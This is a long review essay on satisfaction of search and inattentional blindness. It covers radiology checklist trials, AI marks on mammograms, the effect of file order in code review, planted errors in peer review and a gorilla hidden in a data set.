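Everyone in the main group of the breast cancer experiment read the scan with the mass, so there is no false alarm rate for the question about breast cancer, and some of the 33 who said no may have had a vague sense of something at the edge of the scan. The surgeons' answers about the loose screw and the misplaced nerve fit this possibility. Only 4 of 32 said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 said they had noticed at least one of the two when asked about each by name. Some of the 13 may have been reluctant to mention it at first, and others may have said yes because the question suggested it.

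A faint impression does little for a patient unless it makes the reader look again, so a specific question is more useful while the image is still on the screen.

### When a first find narrows the search

Williams and colleagues distinguish the misses in their study from satisfaction of search, in which people miss a target they know to look for, usually of the same kind as the one they found first. Their radiologists missed abnormalities that nobody had asked them to find. But the scan with the breast mass also contained 11 lung nodules, so the radiologists were probably finding nodules as they scrolled past the mass. As the perceptual set explanation suggests, each find may have tuned their search template more closely to small white spots, adding to the narrowing that the instruction had already caused.

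Finding nodules did not by itself make radiologists miss the mass. Of the 30 who had a list, 29 reported nodules and 29 reported the mass in the same scan. Finding nodules might still cause misses when the task is narrow. To test this, researchers would need to compare scans with and without the nodules under both the narrow and the broad instruction. If the nodules caused more misses only under the narrow instruction, the two errors would be reinforcing each other.

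An unusual first find might instead make people more alert. In one of Neisser's early experiments, people who noticed one odd event in a film were more likely to notice later ones, though they may just have been more watchful from the start. But watching for one kind of surprise can make people miss another. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a second film he made in 2010 for viewers who were expecting the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events.

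## What checklists and other aids did for radiologists

A checklist seems an obvious remedy for satisfaction of search, because a reader who has to tick off the heart, the ribs and the abdomen can't simply stop at the first nodule. Tuddenham had a similar idea in the 1960s. According to Adamo and colleagues, he wanted radiologists to search each film in a fixed order, such as left to right, and to learn to do this from a device that scanned the film automatically. Berbaum's group did not test a checklist until 2006, and they got the idea from an experiment with a different purpose.

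### Talking through the search

In 2000, Berbaum and colleagues had 20 observers describe their search aloud, to separate recognition errors from decision errors. The observers read 58 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays showed native abnormalities. The observers also said separately what they would put in a report, so the researchers could see which abnormalities the observers had considered but left out.

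Talking seemed to protect the readers from satisfaction of search. When the researchers excluded reports of the nodule, the area under the ROC curve was no smaller on X-rays with a nodule than on those without. A small loss appeared only in cases where a reader caught the native abnormality in one version and missed it in the other. Most of these misses were failures of recognition.

All 20 observers talked while they worked, so the evidence for protection comes from comparing them with readers in earlier experiments who had worked silently. Besides becoming more deliberate, each observer might have made up an informal checklist to have something to say. If so, a written checklist should also protect readers who work silently.

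### The written checklist

In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave a checklist to 20 radiologists, who read 57 of the same X-rays with and without the nodule. AuntMinnie's news report on the trial, *A checklist*, describes the X-rays and checklist. Thirty X-rays had subtle but clinically important abnormalities in the lungs, large blood vessels, chest wall or abdomen, and 27 had none. The checklist began with the reader's overall impression, followed by the lungs. The researchers based the items and their order on the most common search patterns among the observers who had talked.

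With the checklist, the nodule did not detectably reduce readers' accuracy on the native abnormalities, but their accuracy was poor whether or not there was a nodule. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the observers who had talked (P < .001). The nodule may have had little effect because the readers' accuracy was already low, rather than because the checklist protected them. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the advice to use a checklist against satisfaction of search was not warranted.

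Eighteen of the 20 radiologists called the checklist tedious and time-consuming, and only half would consider using one. Those who were willing had a lower area under the curve than those who were not (0.64 against 0.71), and the nodule affected them more. Perhaps less accurate readers are more open to help.

The researchers suspected that the checklist disrupted each reader's own way of searching. Readers who talked could follow their usual order, while those with the checklist had to follow someone else's. Readers also had to turn away from the X-ray to use the checklist.

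### The spoken checklist

In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) used a spoken checklist so that readers could keep their eyes on the image. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and half of the X-rays contained another abnormality. The group's 2015 experiment had the same design, and in it the nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. With the spoken checklist, radiologists were still substantially more reluctant when the nodule was present (P < .001). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the checklist did not eliminate or reduce the effect, but that it was useful for organising the search and the report, particularly for students.

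The 2006 and 2016 trials concern different kinds of miss. In the older experiments on film, the nodule had lowered accuracy, and the researchers hoped a checklist would prevent that. In Berbaum and colleagues' 2015 experiment, the nodule had not lowered accuracy, so the spoken checklist could help only by making readers more willing to report what they had seen, and it did not do so.

Both trials are weaker than a randomised comparison, because the researchers compared each checklist with an earlier experiment instead of with readers working at the same time without a checklist. But neither trial gives any reason to think that a checklist protects radiologists.

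The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues could easily give readers the opposite impression. It cites both trials, contrasts them with single-target searches, where checklists can help, and then states that checklists "did affect" the rate of these errors. The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the contrast makes no sense without it and the next sentence suggests that checklists may work less well when an image can contain several targets.

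### Students with a list

Checklists may do more for people who have not yet learned a search pattern of their own. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, tested this with 40 students in the last three years of a six-year medical course in Maastricht. After a 15-minute lecture on reading chest X-rays, the students had an hour to look at 18 X-rays and type a description of anything abnormal. A randomly chosen half could use a checklist of anatomical areas, with the lungs last. For each area, it listed common pitfalls and diagnoses that doctors often miss.

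| X-rays | Average score with the checklist | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Several abnormalities (13 X-rays)** | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| **One abnormality (3 X-rays)** | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| **Normal (2 X-rays)** | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The difference on X-rays with several abnormalities was statistically significant (p = 0.04) and amounted to about three more abnormalities found across the 13 X-rays. The other two differences were not significant. Three X-rays with a single abnormality could hardly have revealed a benefit, so we can't conclude that the checklist works only when there are several abnormalities.

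The result also doesn't show that the checklist reduced satisfaction of search. The students never saw the same abnormality with and without another beside it, so the checklist may just have helped them find or name more abnormalities of every sort. Of the 20 students who used it, 13 said it helped them remember what to look for. Students also earned a point for each abnormality they found, so if the checklist encouraged guessing, it would tend to raise their scores. Those with the checklist did no worse on the normal X-rays, but there were only two, which is too few to rule out an effect from guessing.

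Kok and colleagues did not record whether students consulted the checklist while searching or only at the end, which may matter. They cite a study of heart and lung diagnosis in which checking a first diagnosis against a list improved accuracy, but only if people could go back to the patient's information while using it. Without that information, people can't check what the list reminds them they missed.

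### A yes or no for every target

The clearest benefit comes from searches with no medical content. Adamo and colleagues mention that checklists can help people search for both specific and broadly defined targets. In this laboratory version of the incidental finding problem, people looked for three particular pictures and three broad categories, and the researchers tried several ways to help them miss fewer of the category items.

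They first inserted a reminder every ten displays, which put a red box around one object and asked people whether that object was a target. Next, they tried the same thing with only one picture and one category to remember. In another experiment, they asked first whether each display contained any of the pictures and then whether it contained anything from the categories. Finally, they listed all six targets beside the display and made people click "yes" or "no" for each one before moving on.

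| What people did | Category items missed |
|---|---|
| **Saw reminders, with three categories to remember** | 30% |
| **Saw reminders, with one category to remember** | 26% |
| **Answered two questions per display** | 35% |
| **Clicked "yes" or "no" for each of six targets** | 18% |

Only the full checklist helped, and people using it took about 8.5 seconds per display, compared with about three when they answered two questions. Part of the gain may have come from targets being more common, which makes people miss fewer of them. Targets appeared in 70% of the displays in the checklist experiment but in only half in the others. In an earlier experiment without a checklist, people missed 37% of category items when these were rare and 23% when they were as common as the specific pictures.

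The checklist did not eliminate satisfaction of search. People missed 1.3% of the specific pictures when a display contained one of them and 4.5% when it contained two, even though they had to answer a question about each by name. Category items showed no such effect. People missed about 18% of them whether or not the display also contained a specific picture.

These category items were easy to recognise. People judged them correctly 98% of the time when a red box drew attention to them. In ordinary searches, people missed them because they never looked at them or looked without considering what they were. A separate question about each target gave people a reason to look and consider. But a radiologist can give a faint rib fracture full attention and still not be sure that it is there.

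### Short lists and report templates

Radiologists could not click "yes" or "no" for every disease that might appear in a chest scan, so one alternative is a short list of general prompts. Lavender and Greer (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, tested one with 32 radiologists at cancer centres in Guangzhou, most of them still in training. The study used the scans from the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which two-thirds of radiologists missed a large breast mass while marking lung nodules. After each scan, 18 of the radiologists answered on their phones whether they had followed their search patterns, whether they had checked their blind spots, and whether they were satisfied with their searching.

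The list made no difference to how many radiologists reported the breast mass, which 78% of those with the list and 79% of those without it failed to report. It also had no detectable effect on how many noticed the swollen lymph nodes (58% with the list and 50% without). The radiologists with the list found somewhat fewer lung nodules (55% against 62%), but this could be chance. Lavender and Greer had calculated that they needed 128 participants, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

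The answers to the questions are more informative than the comparison. For the scan with the breast mass, 16 of the 18 radiologists said they had checked their blind spots and 17 said they were satisfied with their search. Fourteen of the 18 did not report the mass, so at least 12 of them had just confirmed that they had checked their blind spots. People cannot reliably say where they have looked, so asking them whether they searched thoroughly is unlikely to reveal gaps in their search.

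A report template is a checklist that the radiologist has to fill in. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* describes a pilot study of templates for patients with a newly diagnosed brain tumour. Twelve of the 17 items about the tumour were missing from 7% to 46% of the ordinary free-text reports, and the four items about other conditions were missing from 18% to 85%. The template reports were more complete and took about eight minutes each.

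But a more complete report does not necessarily reflect a more complete search, because a radiologist writing freely may inspect the blood vessels, find nothing wrong and not mention them. The template reports also missed three abnormalities that appeared in the free-text reports: a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, a bulging artery and a small stroke. The template included questions about tumours, blood vessels and the signs of a recent stroke, so the expert who filled it in overlooked each abnormality despite a question about it. Lavender and Greer also cite a 2014 study in which a checklist-style report for CT scans of the face and jaw did not make radiologists any more accurate about abnormalities they had been overlooking.

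Training people to search systematically has been tested less than giving them a checklist. The 2006 and 2016 trials gave a search order to radiologists who already had their own, so they are a poor test of Tuddenham's proposal to teach one from the start. Kok and colleagues cite research suggesting that following a fixed order matters more than which order is used. They think that students who practise with a checklist might eventually run through it from memory, but their experiment lasted a single session. In 2021, Adamo and colleagues still listed training among the remedies that needed study.

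### Dyes that draw the eye

Other aids change the image. Radiologists can give a patient a contrast agent, a dye that makes part of the body stand out on an X-ray, but Adamo and colleagues report that satisfaction of search was worse on contrast images than on plain X-rays. The researchers who found this suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from everything else.

*Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies* describes a test of this explanation. Ten radiologists read plain X-rays and contrast images of the same patients while the researchers tracked their eyes. They spent significantly less time looking at the areas without dye than at the same areas on the plain X-rays. When they missed something on a plain X-ray, they had usually looked at it but failed to recognise it or dismissed it. On the contrast images, they missed things mainly because of faulty scanning.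 The researchers chose patients for whom contrast had caused the largest drop in detection, so the experiment is better evidence for the cause of the effect than for its size.

Contrast images are the only case here in which readers mainly failed to look in the right places. A list of places to look might therefore help more with these images than it did with ordinary chest X-rays, but the checklist trials of 2006 and 2016 didn't include them.

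### Software that marks a lesion

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. It might reduce satisfaction of search by sparing readers the work of finding the first abnormality, or worsen it, since a mark draws the eye much as dye does.

Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, simulated a perfect program that always marked a nodule added to a chest X-ray and never marked anything else. Sixteen observers read 57 X-rays with and without the nodule. They reported more of the nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without the marks (49 against 43, P < .01). But the nodule still made them worse at detecting the abnormalities already on the X-rays, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.68 to 0.65. The drop was about as large as in the earlier experiment,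 with no significant difference between the two (P = .52).

The marks may also have made readers more cautious, because their threshold for reporting native abnormalities was higher than in the earlier experiment, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that readers with the marks may have searched less for other abnormalities. The evidence on such software is mixed, as Adamo and colleagues cite a later experiment by Schartz's group as an exception to this disappointing result.

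The 2007 experiment also helps in interpreting the checklist trial. On X-rays without the nodule, where the program had nothing to mark, readers had an area of 0.68, the same as the average for readers with the checklist. Both groups read 57 chest X-rays. If these were the same X-rays, then probably the checklist didn't make its users less accurate than normal, and the observers who talked aloud were unusually accurate. Readers differ, so this is only a suggestion, but talking aloud may be of interest as more than a forerunner of the checklist.

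### AI marks on mammograms

Modern AI is much better at finding cancers than the software of 2007, and radiologists now often read mammograms with its marks on the screen. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports an eye-tracking comparison of mammogram reading with and without AI. With AI, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, looked at the area around the lesion for longer (5.4 seconds on average, against 4.4), and looked at less of the breast (9.5%, against 11.1%).

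The researchers call this a more efficient search. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) also presents it as a benefit, because radiologists can give more attention to suspicious areas. It is a benefit as long as the AI marks everything that matters. If it marks one cancer and misses another, the missed cancer is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

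In a smaller experiment, readers found fewer of the cancers that an AI tool had missed when they used the tool than when they read without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported the experiment in July 2026. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader detected 71% of these (about ten) without AI but only 39% (five or six) with it. With AI, readers' eyes also made slightly fewer and shorter stops on these cases.

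Chen's team considers this a sign of automation bias, the tendency to lean on a machine's advice. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was nothing to find. They also cleared more of the healthy breasts that the AI had marked by mistake, 39% with AI and 21% without it. A higher threshold for recalling patients would explain both results, since it lowers both detection and false alarms. The slight changes in eye movements suggest that readers may also have searched a little less.

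The experiment had only ten readers, and all of them read the cases without AI first. The researchers also chose cases with far more AI errors than a clinic would see. This was necessary to study the errors, but it means that the 32-point drop is not an estimate of the harm in ordinary screening.

Neither mammography study directly tests whether marking one lesion lowers detection of another in the same image. A direct test would need three versions of each mammogram with a subtle, unmarked cancer: one with no other lesion, one with a second lesion that the AI has not marked, and one with that second lesion marked. Any drop in detection from the first version to the second would be ordinary satisfaction of search, and any further drop in the third would be due to the mark. The 2007 experiment comes closest to this test, and it suggests that marking a lesion neither eliminates satisfaction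 of search nor makes it much worse.

*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a checklist designed to stop people following bad AI advice. Fourteen radiographers, who take X-rays and often give a first opinion on them, assessed five sets of bone X-rays with AI advice, then assessed the same five again with the same advice and the checklist. Eleven got the same share right both times, and three did worse, one of them falling from 80% to 40%. But the researchers used only cases in which the AI was correct, so the study couldn't show whether the checklist stops people following bad advice. The three whose scores fell were doubting good advice or their own correct answers.

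### What a list leaves unchanged

A checklist of places to look can prevent only the misses that come from not looking. In the eye-tracking experiments on chest X-rays, those made up at most about 30% of missed nodules. The gain would be smaller than that, because a radiologist sent to the right spot may still not recognise the nodule.

Looking longer may not help either, since the radiologists in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* missed abnormalities they had looked at for several seconds. Listing "ribs" on a checklist teaches such readers nothing more about how a faint fracture looks.

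A checklist also doesn't change how sure a radiologist must be before reporting a finding. Suppose she has found a nodule and reaches the item for ribs. She sees a thin line that could be a fracture or an overlapping blood vessel, decides it is too doubtful to mention, and ticks the box. If the line is a fracture, it goes unreported even though she used the checklist as intended. This is probably what happened in the 2016 trial, where the whole problem was the radiologists' reluctance to report.

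Unlike a list of places to look, a list that names a target replaces a search template that is too narrow. That is why nearly all of Williams and colleagues' radiologists reported the breast mass when a list named it, whereas asking about blind spots did not help. Such lists work only if the target is easy to recognise, as the breast mass was, and somebody has thought to include it. Some of Kok and colleagues' students worried that an item such as "rib fractures" would make them forget everything else that can go wrong with a rib. Four students wanted a shorter list and four a longer one.

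The trials barely cover CT scans. The 2006 and 2016 experiments used chest X-rays, which a radiologist can look over in less than a minute. Readers who find a nodule on a CT scan hurry through the remaining slices, so a list that slowed them down might help. Lavender and Greer used CT scans, but their radiologists answered the questions only after finishing each scan, and the questions did not point them to any particular part of it.

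### The advice in 2026

Reviews still recommend checklists. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, published in January 2026, suggests that radiologists avoid satisfaction of search in mammography by surveying the whole image before concentrating on the main finding, searching again after assessing it, and using a standardised checklist.

The evidence for these aids is uneven. Researchers have tested only the checklist directly against satisfaction of search in radiologists, and it failed, though they tested it on chest X-rays, not mammograms. The second search has some support from laboratory experiments, in which people did better when they returned to a display later with the first target removed. But a radiologist who looks again immediately has had no break and still sees the first lesion. Surveying the whole image first is sensible if the reader can manage it, but this is harder when the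 main finding is a dense mass that is obvious at a glance or a lump the patient has already reported.

AI is the newest proposed remedy. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, from March 2026, suggests using it for an independent second reading. In the paper's hypothetical example, an ultrasound scan has shown a suspicious lesion in a woman's left breast. The radiologist finds it on the mammogram, where the AI has also given it a high risk score, and stops looking before noticing a small cluster of calcifications in the right breast that may be an early cancer. But the AI's score is part of what satisfies the radiologist in this example. For its second reading to be usefully independent, the AI would have to hide its marks until the radiologist had finished searching both breasts.

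## Second errors in code, written reports and data

A chest X-ray is all in view at once, but reviewers work through a long document or a set of files over time, usually from the top. By the time they reach an error near the end, they have been reading for a while and may already have found another. If they miss it, the cause could be satisfaction of search, but it could equally be fatigue or lack of time.

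To tell these apart, researchers would need matched cases with the later error in the same place in both versions. The main experiments on code review and scientific peer review do not use such cases, so their evidence on satisfaction of search is indirect. There is more evidence for reading order and inattentional blindness.

### Files at the end of the list

Software developers usually check one another's changes to a program before the changes go into use. GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code, alphabetically lists the files changed in a "pull request" (a set of changes submitted for review). Many reviewers follow this order. Bacchelli (2022) summarises an earlier study in which reviewers started with the first file listed in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list.

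Files further down the list in a code review attract fewer comments. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found this pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, even after allowing for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters, and whether a file contained tests (code that checks whether the program works). *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) confirmed it, and also found that ordering files by how much they had changed was better than alphabetical order at placing the files that needed most work near the top.

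A file without comments may have nothing wrong with it, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment with seeded errors. They asked 106 developers to review a change to five short Java files as they normally would, without telling them that two of the files contained a bug. According to the notes in the file that calculates discounts, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the calculation leaves out level 2. In the file that calculates shipping costs, a missing "break" instruction adds a second surcharge to parcels for the UK. One randomly chosen group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw them the other way round.

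| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount level left out** | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| **Missing "break"** | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug (the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number who missed it) were 64% lower when its file came last, falling from 34/22 to 18/32. The difference for the missing "break" was not statistically significant (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug is less sensitive to order because reviewers can recognise it as a familiar pattern. One developer who found it habitually checked for missing breaks, having left them out of their own code before. To find the discount bug, a reviewer has to read the notes, understand the code and notice that they disagree.

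That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show that order affects the two bugs differently. Reviewers also found the shipping bug less often when it came last, by nine percentage points, and the true effect of order could be as large for it as for the discount bug.

Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Part of this gap may be time they spent getting their bearings at the start. After the researchers revealed the bugs, 73% of the developers said the position of the discount bug had not affected whether they found it.

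Changing the order of review can change where reviewers miss problems. *Primers or Reminders* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which some developers reviewed the tests before the main program. They found more bugs in the tests than the other developers did and as many in the main program, but fewer places where the main program would be hard to maintain.

The effect of file order on the bugs that survive review is harder to establish. In *Does Order Matter* (September 2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, drawn from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file. They recognised bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the developers' notes. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first place had a missed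 bug, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th place.

Files with a missed bug had an average place of 8.95 in the list, and the others 8.58. This difference is tiny, but it is statistically significant because the analysis covered 756,814 files. Only very large pull requests have a 30th file, so some of the rise may be due to the size of the change. The measure also counts missed bugs loosely. It implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of all the files, but a bug it counts might have been in a part of the file that the earlier change did not touch.

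Size has a clearer effect on reviewers' comments. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut them by about 60%. Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This could mean comments do little to prevent bugs, or that reviewers comment most on the files that are hardest to get right.

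Reading order therefore affects where reviewers comment, and in one experiment it affected whether they found a bug. In an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64% of 1,355 developers were worried or unsure about whether alphabetical order made them overlook bugs. Neither the comments nor the later bug fixes show whether a reviewer who had just found a bug was more likely to miss another.

### After one bug has turned up

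Fregnan and colleagues' experiment allows a rough test of whether finding one bug affects the chance of finding another, because they reported how many developers found neither bug, one bug or both. Of the 106 developers, 52 found the discount bug and 50 found the shipping bug. If finding one made no difference to finding the other, about 24.5 developers (52 × 50 ÷ 106) should have found both, and 26 did. The researchers also tested whether developers stopped looking after finding one bug and found no sign of it (p = 0.888).

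The same counts can be grouped by file position. If satisfaction of search explained why developers neglected the last file, those who had found the bug in the first file should have done worse on the last one than those who had missed it.

| Bug in the first file | Developers | Found the bug in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| **Found** | 60 | 26 (43%) |
| **Missed** | 46 | 16 (35%) |

They did slightly better. Both comparisons count every developer, so they avoid the artefact that comes from dropping cases by the order of finds.

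But they have another weakness, because some developers are better reviewers than others or try harder. Suppose half of the 106 find each bug 70% of the time and the other half only 25% of the time. Nearly half of the group would find each bug, much as in the experiment. But about 29 people would find both, even if finding one had no effect on finding the other, because the strong reviewers often find both and the weak ones often find neither. The 26 who actually found both would then be fewer than expected. Nobody knows how much these developers differed, so the right number for the comparison could be 24.5, 29 or higher.

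Even if the developers had been equally skilled, the experiment could have missed an effect of ordinary size. Developers who found the discount bug were about six percentage points more likely to find the shipping bug than those who didn't, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way. A real loss of ten points, like the one in the forest scenes with hidden faces, would be within that margin.

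Matched cases would control for reviewers' skill if researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to either the change with both bugs or the same change with one bug corrected.

Spadini and colleagues tested whether seeing another reviewer's comment about a bug makes people overlook other kinds of bug. This matters because code reviewers on most platforms can see one another's comments, while scientific reviewers usually judge a paper separately at first. In the experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change had three seeded bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The rest saw the same code with no comment.

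In one change, the comment was about a missing check for null, the value a program gets when the data it expects is absent. Reviewers seldom look for a missing check when the data comes from another part of the program, because they expect that part to have checked it. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code gives a wrong answer. Reviewers normally look for those.

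| Comment was about | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing null check** | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| **Missing null check** | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| **Corner case** | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| **Corner case** | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference for the second missing null check was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise not consider, without distracting them from other types of bug. To check that developers could be influenced by what they had just seen, they flashed words containing the letter T on the screen after the review, and about 70% of the developers then overestimated how common the letter is.

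The conclusion that comments don't distract is less secure. In both changes, developers who saw a comment found the different type of bug slightly less often. Overall, 27 of 43 found it with a comment (63%) and 30 of 42 without one (71%). With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment would at most have found a trivial effect, but a loss of eight or nine points is about as large as the one seen when a nodule was added to chest X-rays that radiologists read on film. Some developers who missed the null bug in the second change said they had been too focused on algorithmic bugs, as one would expect if their search template had narrowed.

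The experiment also differs from the radiologists' method in two ways that could hide satisfaction of search. First, the bug that the comment pointed out was also in the code given to developers who saw no comment, so some of them may have found it and been affected by finding it. Second, the developers who saw the comment had not found the bug themselves, so they might not have felt that their job was done. However, radiologists still missed other abnormalities when software marked a nodule for them.

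The code experiments provide no evidence for satisfaction of search, but they are too small and too indirect to be strong evidence against it.

### Papers with a fatal flaw

In scientific peer review, unlike in code review, one serious finding may settle the verdict, as with scans from cancer drug trials. If reviewers then stop looking for errors, or stop writing them down, those who reject a paper should list fewer of its errors than those who don't.

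Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Over the course of the study, the researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the papers had been good enough to publish before the researchers added the errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9, so it was not unusual to find none or five.

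Reviewers who rejected a paper found more errors than those who did not. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that chance alone had not decided which patients got which treatment. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it reported this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it.

This would probably have happened even if reviewers did stop early, because people reject papers in which they have found serious errors. Suppose half of the reviewers are thorough and would list five major errors, while the others are hasty and would list two. The thorough ones have more reason to reject the paper. Even if deciding to reject made each of them stop one error early, those who rejected the paper would still list four errors and the others two.

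A direct test would be to correct the randomisation error in half of the copies and compare how many of the other eight major errors each group of reviewers listed. The comparison still wouldn't separate errors that reviewers missed from errors they noticed but didn't report. Someone who thinks a trial is worthless may see no point in mentioning a doubtful statistical test.

Other studies with planted errors show that reviewers miss many of them. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. In the same year, Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers a made-up manuscript. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

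These low scores aren't evidence of satisfaction of search, because no reviewer saw a paper with only one of the errors. Each error may just be hard to find. Like the discount bug, an unsupported conclusion is visible only when a reader compares two passages. Fregnan and colleagues cite research by Baum and others in which developers with a larger working memory were better at finding bugs spread over several places, while working memory made little difference for other bugs. If finding one error takes up working memory, it should most hinder the search for errors of this sort, but none of these experiments tested that.

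Training and reminders have helped reviewers about as little as checklists helped radiologists. Schroter and colleagues trained some reviewers in person and gave others a self-study package, and both methods had only small effects on how many errors the reviewers found. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results, which is a different outcome from how many errors reviewers catch.

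### Errors that nobody was looking for

The largest effect in Spadini and colleagues' experiment was on a bug that reviewers don't normally consider. Only 2 of 17 developers found the second missing null check unprompted, compared with 13 of 21 who had read a comment about the first. Some of those who missed it said they had concentrated on the logic of the code, and others said they generally assume the data they receive is valid. Their search template was too narrow to include the bug. Naming the type of bug widened the template, much as a list of abnormalities led radiologists to the breast mass they would otherwise have scrolled past.

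This is close to inattentional blindness but not a pure case of it, because a developer may have read the line, noticed the missing check, and decided that checking was another programmer's job. That would be a decision error, and the comment would have worked by clarifying what counts as a bug in this review.

Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, ran a more conventional test of inattentional blindness with written reports. They gave 90 physicians, none of them radiologists, four radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities, grade how serious they were and suggest what to do next. The researchers had inserted a sentence that didn't belong in the middle of one report, between sentences about the bones and the spine. It was either a line from an eye examination, recording that the pupils reacted normally to light, or a warning not to blink from the television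 series *Doctor Who*.

Only 10 of the 46 physicians who received the eye examination noticed it (21.7%), compared with 33 of the 44 who received the television quotation (75.0%). The paper's description of its method puts the quotation in Format A, but its table puts it in Format B. Only the table's version produces the published percentages, because 46 physicians completed Format A and 44 completed Format B.

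The 21.7% probably understates how many physicians saw the line about the pupils. The form asked them to describe abnormalities, so a physician who noticed a line about normal pupils had little reason to mention it. Nobody asked afterwards whether they had seen it, and Kates and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have detected the sentence without writing about it. Physicians who noticed the quotation had more reason to mention it, because a line from a television programme is odd in a medical report. The difference in how often they noticed the two sentences is therefore also likely to be smaller than it seems.

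Even so, a quarter of the physicians did not mention a line of television dialogue inserted in a medical report, though the researchers' colleagues had found it easily when told to look for it. This is the best evidence here that people can overlook out-of-place text. Senior physicians noticed the line more often than those still in training (61% versus 43%), but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.13).

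Reading text may protect against some kinds of inattentional blindness. Most radiologists missed the gorilla in the lung scan, whereas three-quarters of the physicians noticed the quotation. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that people read a report one sentence after another, so they notice when a sentence about blinking follows one about bones. The line about the pupils fits better because it is medical, correctly phrased and reassuring. If this is right, the errors most likely to get past a reader are those that fit their surroundings, such as a plausible figure in the wrong column. Experiments that seed absurd errors would then make reviewers look more observant than they are.

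Of the physicians who noticed the stray sentence, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" beside it and drew a smiling face. In a real report, a sentence from the wrong examination might mean that somebody had mixed up two patients' records.

### A gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, hid a gorilla in a data set. They made up a body mass index (weight relative to height) and a one-day step count for each of 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. A plot of steps against body mass index shows a gorilla waving.

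One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data. Among the 33 students in the comparison, the odds of discovering the gorilla in the data were 4.8 times higher without the hypotheses (P = 0.034). The probability of finding it rose by a smaller factor. If a quarter of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, for example, odds 4.8 times higher would mean that just over 60% of the others did.

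With so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The students with hypotheses also had more to do. They had about twice the odds of giving up early or never starting, though that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21).

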